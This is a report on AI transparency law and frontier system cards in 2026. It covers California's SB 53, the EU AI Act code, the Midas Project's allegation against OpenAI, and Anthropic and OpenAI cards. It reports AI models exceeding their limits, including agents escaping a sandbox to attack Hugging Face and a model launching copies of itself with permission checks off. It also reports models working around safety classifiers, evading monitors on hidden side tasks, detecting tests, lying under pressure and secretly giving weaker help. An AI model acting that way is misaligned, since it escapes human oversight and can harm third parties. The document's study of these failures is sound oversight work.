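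The first is the Model Documentation Form, where developers record the model's architecture and size, its intended uses, how they trained it, where the training data came from, how they checked the data for biases, and how much computing and energy the training used. The form marks each item for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules), for national authorities, or for downstream companies. Regulators get their items only when they ask. Downstream companies can request information they need, and signatories should normally answer within 14 days.

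The second is the Safety and Security Model Report, which covers models with systemic risk. In it, the developer describes the model and its behavior, explains how it identified and tested for risks, sets out its safeguards, and gives its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes available reports from outside evaluators. The report is close to a system card, but the developer must also justify the decision to release the model. The table compares these documents with the ones SB 53 requires.

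| Document | Main contents | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Basic facts, intended uses and, from large developers, catastrophic-risk results | The public | At or before deployment |
| Internal-use summary (SB 53) | Catastrophic risks from a large developer's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
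| Model Documentation Form (EU code) | Design, size, training data, computing and energy | Regulators on request, and downstream companies for some items | Ready when the model enters the EU market |
| Training-content summary (EU AI Act) | Main sources of training data | The public | When the model enters the EU market |
| Safety and Security Model Report (EU code) | Risk assessment, safeguards and reasons for release | The AI Office | When the model enters the EU market, with a short extension in some cases |

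The EU form covers the origin of the data and the search for bias, so it preserves more of the original proposals for datasheets and model cards than SB 53 does. It also covers the figures on data, computing and energy that large developers have been most reluctant to publish. But the public sees almost none of this information. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the form, and they need to publish summaries of their Model Reports only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A large developer in California must publish its summaries regardless.

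A company may tell a regulator in confidence about a weakness that it would never describe to attackers or competitors. But outside researchers then have nothing to check, and a job applicant rejected by a model, one of the readers Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, cannot ask for the form.

The training-content summary is the main exception. In its template, the Commission asks developers to name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they took the most material. SB 53 has no such requirement, but another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training data.

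### Other states and federal purchasing

California's approach has spread to New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws with SB 53 because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the terms she agreed with legislators, developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the law would take effect on 1 January 2027. A company that sells nationwide will probably write one document for all three states if their requirements stay similar.

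The federal government has used its power as a customer to require disclosure. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, told agencies that buy large language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to send feedback, and model, system or data cards. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The rule implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so it has little to do with catastrophic risk. As with an electronics datasheet, the buyer can make the document a condition of the contract. The rule provides nothing to members of the public affected by the model, and a developer that doesn't want federal business can ignore it.

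### What authorities can enforce in December 2026

Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

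On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had applied to AI developers in the EU for a year. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect these enforcement powers.

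The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU. In California, a single fine is capped at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of the previous year's revenue for any liable company, since only companies with revenue above $500 million are liable. Fines for several violations could add up to more.

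The AI Office has few staff relative to its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The office can also learn of problems through complaints. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), describes separate channels for the public, whistleblowers, and downstream companies that think a developer's documentation falls short. The last channel may be the most useful for model documentation, since these companies need the information and can tell when it is missing.

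The AI Office quickly used the mildest of its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. The office seems to have issued no fines by early December.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a bill was before Congress in November, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so such a bill could replace California's reporting duties with stronger or weaker ones.

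### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the basis for the allegation, a comparison between two sets of OpenAI's own documents.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the new law. It promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, and the tier would determine the precautions. The EU's Code of Practice singles out the same four risks, so OpenAI seems to have written the framework with both laws in mind.

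OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger OpenAI itself had been warning about.

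OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

The statute makes this a serious allegation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it apparently failed to follow its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it left the results out of reports that had to summarise them. OpenAI's best defence is that the older ratings are the promised assessments under another name. That could work for cyberattacks and weapons, which both frameworks cover. It is much weaker for loss of control, and perhaps for manipulation, since OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

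The allegation does not show that Astra was unsafe, or that OpenAI never studied loss of control. A court would also have to decide how to count the violations. If it counted each of the three releases once, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

No public enforcement action over the missing tiers seems to have followed by early December. The state did investigate OpenAI, but over a different matter. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had subpoenaed the company about incidents involving its models, and that his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

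### Incidents before release

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the website that had done much to spread model cards. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

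No transparency report on these models was due, because OpenAI had not deployed them. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before SB 53 requires it to tell the public anything about it. Giving outside testers access does not trigger this requirement either, since the statute excludes access for evaluation. That exclusion is sensible, because a developer would otherwise have to publish test results before the testers had produced them. But a card published at release comes too late to help anyone harmed during development.

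Cards for released models would not have filled the gap. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes its safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. A system card can accurately describe the product but reveal little about how a version without those safeguards behaves in the laboratory.

SB 53 has a separate duty to report critical safety incidents, which applies before deployment too. It failed to cover the attack for a different reason, as the law's four types of incident show:

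- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

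The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion of damage. The fourth type of incident comes closest to fitting, but it requires both deception of the developer and an increase in catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Wiener thought that the narrower law was a mistake and that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

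The law does provide some information about unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the office must also publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, using anonymised and combined information. Even if the attack had qualified, readers could not have learned from this report which company was responsible.

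OpenAI disclosed the attack and then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not cover a model that damaged a public service without exposing confidential information. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and those did not trigger the law either, so the gap was not limited to one unusual case.

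The EU's rules came closer to working. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the AI Act and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, nonetheless complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the office after it published the post. Herbosch also warns that future incidents may not be reportable, partly because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

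Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's first page cites two older laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and test environments, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, Barmann reports. No court has yet tested the allegations. If the state wins, general laws against deception could do more to keep safety documents accurate than the law that specifically requires those documents.

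### A higher floor or minimal compliance

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long study of SB 53 on 10 November. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi (2026) and 12 co-writers led by Scott Singer, presents the law as a response to a dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. It relies on companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

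Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" but recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The writers are well informed but not entirely detached. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that first proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

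The law has raised minimum standards in some respects. It settled when a report is due, extended the duty to publish one to companies that never signed a pledge, and made it punishable for a large developer to knowingly make false statements about catastrophic risk. The Midas Project's allegation is an example of this progress. Under the pledges, a watchdog that found OpenAI ignoring its own framework could only have embarrassed the company, but now it can ask the attorney general to act.

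But SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, and each large developer writes much of that standard itself. As Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that promises to place every model in a tier for loss of control can visibly break that promise, whereas one that promises to consider loss of control where appropriate hardly can. SB 53 thus penalises precision unless officials insist on it, and Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be.

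OpenAI's two frameworks could be an early sign of decoupling. The company wrote one document for regulators and continued to judge its models by another. OpenAI did run and publish extensive tests under the older framework, so this is not an empty formality. But if its practice differs from the legally binding document, readers of that document will misunderstand how the company makes decisions.

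Legal liability also affects what companies are willing to write. The California complaint quotes OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards as evidence that it misled people, which gives companies a reason to avoid empty reassurance. But the complaint also cites OpenAI's long record of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew the danger. To reduce legal risk, a lawyer might advise a company to promise less and admit less, which would make its next system card less useful to everyone else.

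The best protection against this is to let someone outside the company see the underlying evidence. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their documents, but it gives the public no right to see them and creates no body to repeat the tests. The EU has gone further towards verification by giving the AI Office the power to examine models directly, though the office has a small staff and the EU requires much less disclosure to the public.

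## What frontier system cards contain in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and published their system card the same day. The contents list of the *System Card* (2026) runs to page 210. In the card, the company rates the model under its own Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework it wrote for California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

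### One model under two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos permits more of that work, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

For cybersecurity, blocking has two steps. First, a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags any conversation that seems related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which ones to block. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers the blocked requests.

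The classifiers have a large effect on hacking ability. ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's tests, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 milestones toward a working attack a model reaches. Mythos reached 11.8 on average in a single uninterrupted attempt. Anthropic gave no figure for Fable because the classifiers fired consistently in all the hacking tests, which left Fable performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore described the model as its strongest yet at hacking but concluded that the public version gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. That conclusion depends on the classifiers continuing to work, and Anthropic judged that bypassing them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

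Safeguards can also make a product worse in ways that a description of the weights alone would not reveal. Paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic printed both scores in one table and explained the gap in a footnote. In July, users of the previous version, Fable 5, had complained that it had become less intelligent. Outside testers took a day to work out that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Paddo also noticed that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack had worked on the fallback model.

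Anthropic also tested versions that no customer can use, including snapshots from earlier in training and a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards and seldom refuses. Anthropic tries to state which version each test used, but the card is inconsistent. One passage says Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and another says it has none. The summary of the catastrophic-risk tests says they all used the final snapshot, but two pages later Anthropic explains that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version.

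### What fills the pages

The longest section, at 49 pages, is about alignment, which here means whether the model behaves as its developer intended. General capabilities such as coding and mathematics take up 40 pages. Tests for catastrophic risks from weapons and loss of control take up 31 pages, the model's welfare 27, harmful requests 18, cybersecurity 14, and misuse of the model as an agent 13.

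The capabilities section is the most useful for buyers. Anthropic reports, for example, that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding tests at roughly half the cost per task. The section on harmful requests covers child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but its answers improved when Anthropic added the safety instructions it uses on its own website. Companies that build on the model without those instructions don't get that improvement.

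The section on agents includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of such attacks.

The welfare section has no counterpart in the 2019 template. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances, offered it choices between tasks, and looked for signs of distress in its training and use. The model described its situation in mildly positive terms, but often said its training might be the only reason for these answers, which is a good reason to treat the interviews as weak evidence about welfare.

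Anthropic says little about training data. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and describes how its web crawler behaves. It does not give proportions. It also does not name the other models, although Chae and colleagues wanted developers to disclose such links between models. Anthropic was no more forthcoming in June. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

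About three pages cover the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Two other tests measure performance in different languages. No section in the contents list covers how well the model works for users of different ages, sexes or ethnic groups.

### From biology tests to a release decision

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

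The automated tests for CB-1 gave mostly high scores. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the threshold for a notable score on two long virology planning tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. The model did badly at designing DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, and met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

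xAI seems to have used the same virology questions for Grok 4, since it gave the same expert average, and reported a score of 60 percent. The two companies' figures look comparable, but small changes in how a developer runs a test can reorder the results. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test. Under the old version Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, and under the new one it lost by 0.55 to 0.59.

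Anthropic also asked experts to try to plan an attack with the model and to score its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, the result depends heavily on whom the company invites.

In another exercise, five PhD biologists each worked with a specialist in language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best pair with a general microbiologist beat an expert pair on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

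From this evidence, Anthropic judged that the model might have crossed CB-1 and treated it as though it had. The precautions included classifiers that run during conversations, controls on who can bypass them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Its reviewers found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfident estimates and some misreadings of published research. Even so, Anthropic kept the broader restrictions on biology it had introduced with Mythos 5.

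The scores did not determine either rating. Anthropic calls the automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and for CB-2 it relied on its reviewers' account of the model's weaknesses. These reviewers had mostly used the helpful-only version, in which Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are more pronounced, so the evidence was biased towards the lower rating. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence, but that it had readily observed similar weaknesses in the final model. The broader restrictions limit the damage if the rating is wrong.

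A test of influence campaigns raises a similar concern. The helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the higher of its two tiers for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models were reaching the top of the scale and the people they tried to influence were simulated. Both are real flaws, but a test does little to restrain a release if the developer can set aside a high score because of flaws that existed before the test was run.

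Anthropic released the next version on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are again one model with two sets of safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews many system cards, quoted the new biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have changed the answer. He called such ratings "ultimately a function of vibes", though he thought most of the resulting decisions were good.

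### Measuring progress towards automated AI research

Anthropic also assesses whether its models could take over AI research, since this might make progress too fast for anyone to manage. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI research. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

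The developer no longer runs its older automated tests for this purpose, because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. The main evidence is now the experience of its staff, who used Mythos 5.1 extensively before release and found it far from able to replace them. They reported that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished and ignored important instructions.

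Anthropic also runs an internal test called CoBench, which gives the model a copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The company thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5.

Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into a single index, mainly to check whether its models are improving faster than before. It saw no new acceleration. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95 percent confidence interval 158.20 to 169.00) and Opus 5 scored 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11), a difference too small to show which model is more capable.

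METR tested the model before release, and Anthropic published its findings. METR had access for ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It found the model particularly impressive in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model performed below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

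This was a useful second opinion, but METR said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's conclusion about the pace of progress, because the company redacted many of its measurements from the public version of its risk report.

The dispute grew with version 5.2. Mowshowitz writes that, days before his review, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic again decided that its model did not cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. METR's central estimate is just below the doubling that Anthropic looks for, but its upper estimate is well above, so the outside evidence doesn't conclusively support either side.

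### Alignment risk moves from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. A changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records that the company corrected this rating from "low" to "very low" on 25 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeats "very low" for Fable 5. In August the company raised the rating to "low" and kept it there for Mythos 5.1.

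Anthropic attributed the August change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The company deserves credit for publishing a worse rating when it could have defended the old one. But the incidents were already public, and the new rating did not stop the September release.

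Anthropic published other findings that a marketing department would have left out:

- Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to state something it knew to be false when the lie seemed fairly harmless.
- Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching copies of itself with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task.
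- During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

The most worrying results came from LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 percent of the time when it answered without reasoning first, and 13.9 percent when it reasoned. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at such tasks in April, succeeded 15 percent of the time with or without reasoning. Its prompting was equally thorough, but the monitor Anthropic used then was weaker.

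Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its release, because Anthropic's monitoring had also improved. That conclusion is reasonable for the setting with reasoning, but in the setting without it, the newer model evaded a stronger monitor more often than the older model had evaded a weaker one, so Anthropic's oversight had become somewhat less effective.

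A model can behave better on average and still pose more risk, because a more capable model can do greater damage when it misbehaves. *Overview*, a wiki that an outsider built to explain the 244-page card for Mythos Preview, calls this the card's "central paradox". Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8 percent of cases, down from 25 percent two generations earlier, yet it was the Claude model with the greatest alignment-related risk. A customer who read only the behavioural scores would have misunderstood the company's assessment.

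### OpenAI's GPT-6 documents

OpenAI publishes its cards as web pages on its Deployment Safety Hub. On 24 November the hub's front page, *Deployment safety*, listed eight recent documents. Four were cards, including one for an image generator and one for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. The other four were addenda or updates to earlier cards.

Two of these updates concern GPT-6 Luna. One, from October, covers both Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and the other is a 29 October addendum to Luna's card. A customer who wants the full record for Luna therefore has to combine at least three documents. OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the card for a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

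The front page had no card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in November. The company may have documented the model elsewhere.

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and recorded its substantive edits of 9 September in a changelog. The card also reports findings against the company's interest, including that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI responded by monitoring all use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

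In a separate safety overview, OpenAI described a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaved better, or that the monitor missed more. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI also reported that Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only its actions, which makes it more likely that Astra behaved better. But in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort, Apollo Research found signs that Astra had detected it was being tested, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

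The table compares the two companies' main September cards.

| | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Date of card | 1 September, the day of release | 3 September, edited 9 September |
| Length | At least 210 pages | About 28,000 words |
| Biggest dangerous-capability finding | May help people with basic training to make known biological or chemical weapons | "Critical", the highest rating, for cybersecurity |
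| Some of the outside testing | METR on AI research | UK AI Security Institute on cyberattacks, and Apollo Research on awareness of tests |
| Finding against the developer's interest | Less honest under pressure than recent models | Harder to monitor than its predecessor |

The cybersecurity ratings cannot be compared directly because the companies used different frameworks. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of the two tiers in its compliance framework, which covers models that still need human help to complete large-scale operations. OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework, which has had only two capability levels, high and critical, since a revision in April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could attack software supply chains in simulated environments, which included writing malicious code, inventing fake identities and slipping the code into shared repositories.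 Anthropic reported the tiers from the framework it wrote for regulators, whereas the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of failing to report the tiers from its own.

OpenAI's recent cards describe training data in terms as general as Anthropic's. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, lists public information from the internet, information from OpenAI's partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The GPT-5.6 card's description begins in almost the same words.

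Comparisons between OpenAI's own models also need care. In the first GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warned that its scores for older models came from recent snapshots and might differ slightly from those in earlier cards. It also replaced some single scores with curves showing how performance changes with more reasoning effort. The curves are harder to compare with single scores from older cards, but they are more informative, because two developers could publish very different single scores for similar models just by allowing different amounts of reasoning.

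OpenAI's figures for disallowed content can also mislead readers who take them for everyday failure rates, making the product seem much less safe than it is. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used deliberately difficult cases that its existing models handled imperfectly, and it cautioned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google kept the name "model card", and its description of the documents as "simple, structured overviews" is close to the original idea. Its index lists 53 cards, 27 of them last updated in 2026. They cover flagships as well as small and specialised models, including robot controllers and music generators. The latest flagship card, for Gemini 4 Argon, is dated 13 October. The short card for Gemini 3 Pro was not the whole record, because Google put the results on catastrophic risks in a separate frontier safety report.

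The index gives only one date for each card, almost always the date of the latest update. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, is listed as "Updated 27 June 2025", so readers today cannot tell from the index that its first card came out 22 days after the model.

Meta and xAI, which published thin or late documentation in 2025, both have cards for recent models. Free Systems' online collection *Model Cards* includes cards for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (September 2026) and xAI's Grok 4.6 (August), as well as two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro (August). Documentation has therefore spread to developers in both the United States and China, although having a card does not mean the tests behind it were good.

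OpenAI accounts for nine of the 28 entries in the collection and Anthropic for seven. Meta has three entries, while Google, Mistral and Thinking Machines have two each, and the remaining three developers have one each. These numbers depend on which cards were selected for the collection. Google alone had published almost as many cards in 2026 as the whole collection contains.

### The search for one stable record

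Anthropic now publishes its safety evidence in a system card for each release and, on a separate schedule, in a risk report on all its models together. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models and actions up to 15 July.

The risk report describes security for the weights and monitoring of staff's use of models. These apply to every model, so repeating them in each card would waste readers' time. The report also covers some unreleased models, about which SB 53 requires no public report, including two that Anthropic had no plans to release.

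The drawback is that neither document makes sense alone. In the risk report, Anthropic uses eight numbered claims to argue that alignment risk is low. The September card's section on alignment risk mostly lists amendments to that argument. For example, it explains why better results on hidden tasks do not significantly weaken Claim 1, which states that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. A reader without the risk report cannot judge whether the amended argument still works.

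Changes to the thresholds are also easy to miss. In the August report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Someone who reads in two successive cards that a model did not cross a threshold may assume that the threshold was the same for both models, when the company had changed it in between.

OpenAI's updates create a similar problem. In the GPT-5.2 update, OpenAI described its safety measures as largely the same as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader needs all three. The company posted this update on its hub, on its main website and as a PDF. For GPT-5.6, it published a card with the preview in June, promised a new version for general release, and published that replacement, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July. Citations of the GPT-5.6 card therefore need to specify the version.

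Developers have good reason to revise their cards, since models and safeguards change after release and mistakes need correcting. But readers also need to know what the developer had disclosed on the day it released the model, particularly now that a court may have to decide whether the disclosure met a legal deadline. A dated changelog helps if the developer also keeps the old versions available.

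The June card for Fable 5 shows why the original text matters. In the first version, published on 9 June, Anthropic disclosed that the model would secretly give less effective help to people developing advanced language models. The next day, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage, which Jonathon Ready had found in the 319-page document. After an outcry, Anthropic told Wired that it would make the safeguard visible to users. Willison quotes its admission that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the description in the card and recorded the change in its changelog.

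In this case, disclosure led to a better policy within days because someone read a very long document closely and other people repeated what he found. A customer who opened the card a week later would have found the new safeguard in the main text and learned of the earlier one only from the changelog.

The cards for Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 all came out within five months, and few customers can read them that quickly. Specialist reviewers keep up by looking for what has changed since the previous card. Mowshowitz dismissed the training section of the 5.2 card in one sentence because it had not meaningfully changed. This works well for readers who know the earlier cards, but it doesn't help a newcomer who needs the whole picture.

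Outsiders have therefore begun building tools to make system cards easier to read, including the wiki on Mythos Preview. Free Systems turned its 28 entries into trading cards with scores, illustrations and short descriptions, so that visitors can compare models and find gaps in what developers report. Astra's trading card, for example, gives it an ability score of 99 and notes that it still leaves much work unfinished in tests of business processes. The format makes the documents more approachable, but it adds another version to check against the original. Free Systems gives Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 separate trading cards, although Anthropic documented them together. Its newest entries are from September, so the collection lacks Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon.

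## Whether the original purpose survived

The claim that model documentation spread in form but not in substance rests on three premises:

1. The researchers who proposed datasheets and model cards wanted developers to provide test results by group, limits on use, information about data, and a basis for comparing models.
2. Frontier system cards mostly lack these things.
3. The risk tests that replaced them do not do the same job.

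Defenders of the newer documents can reply that developers now disclose far more than they did in 2019, and about much graver risks than a smile classifier's errors. The strength of that reply depends on whether outsiders can use and check what developers publish.

### The original aims

Disaggregated evaluation was the central feature of the model card, its template included out-of-scope uses, and datasheets dealt with data. Comparison between models was always the weakest of the four original aims, because a list of headings does not specify which tests to run. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

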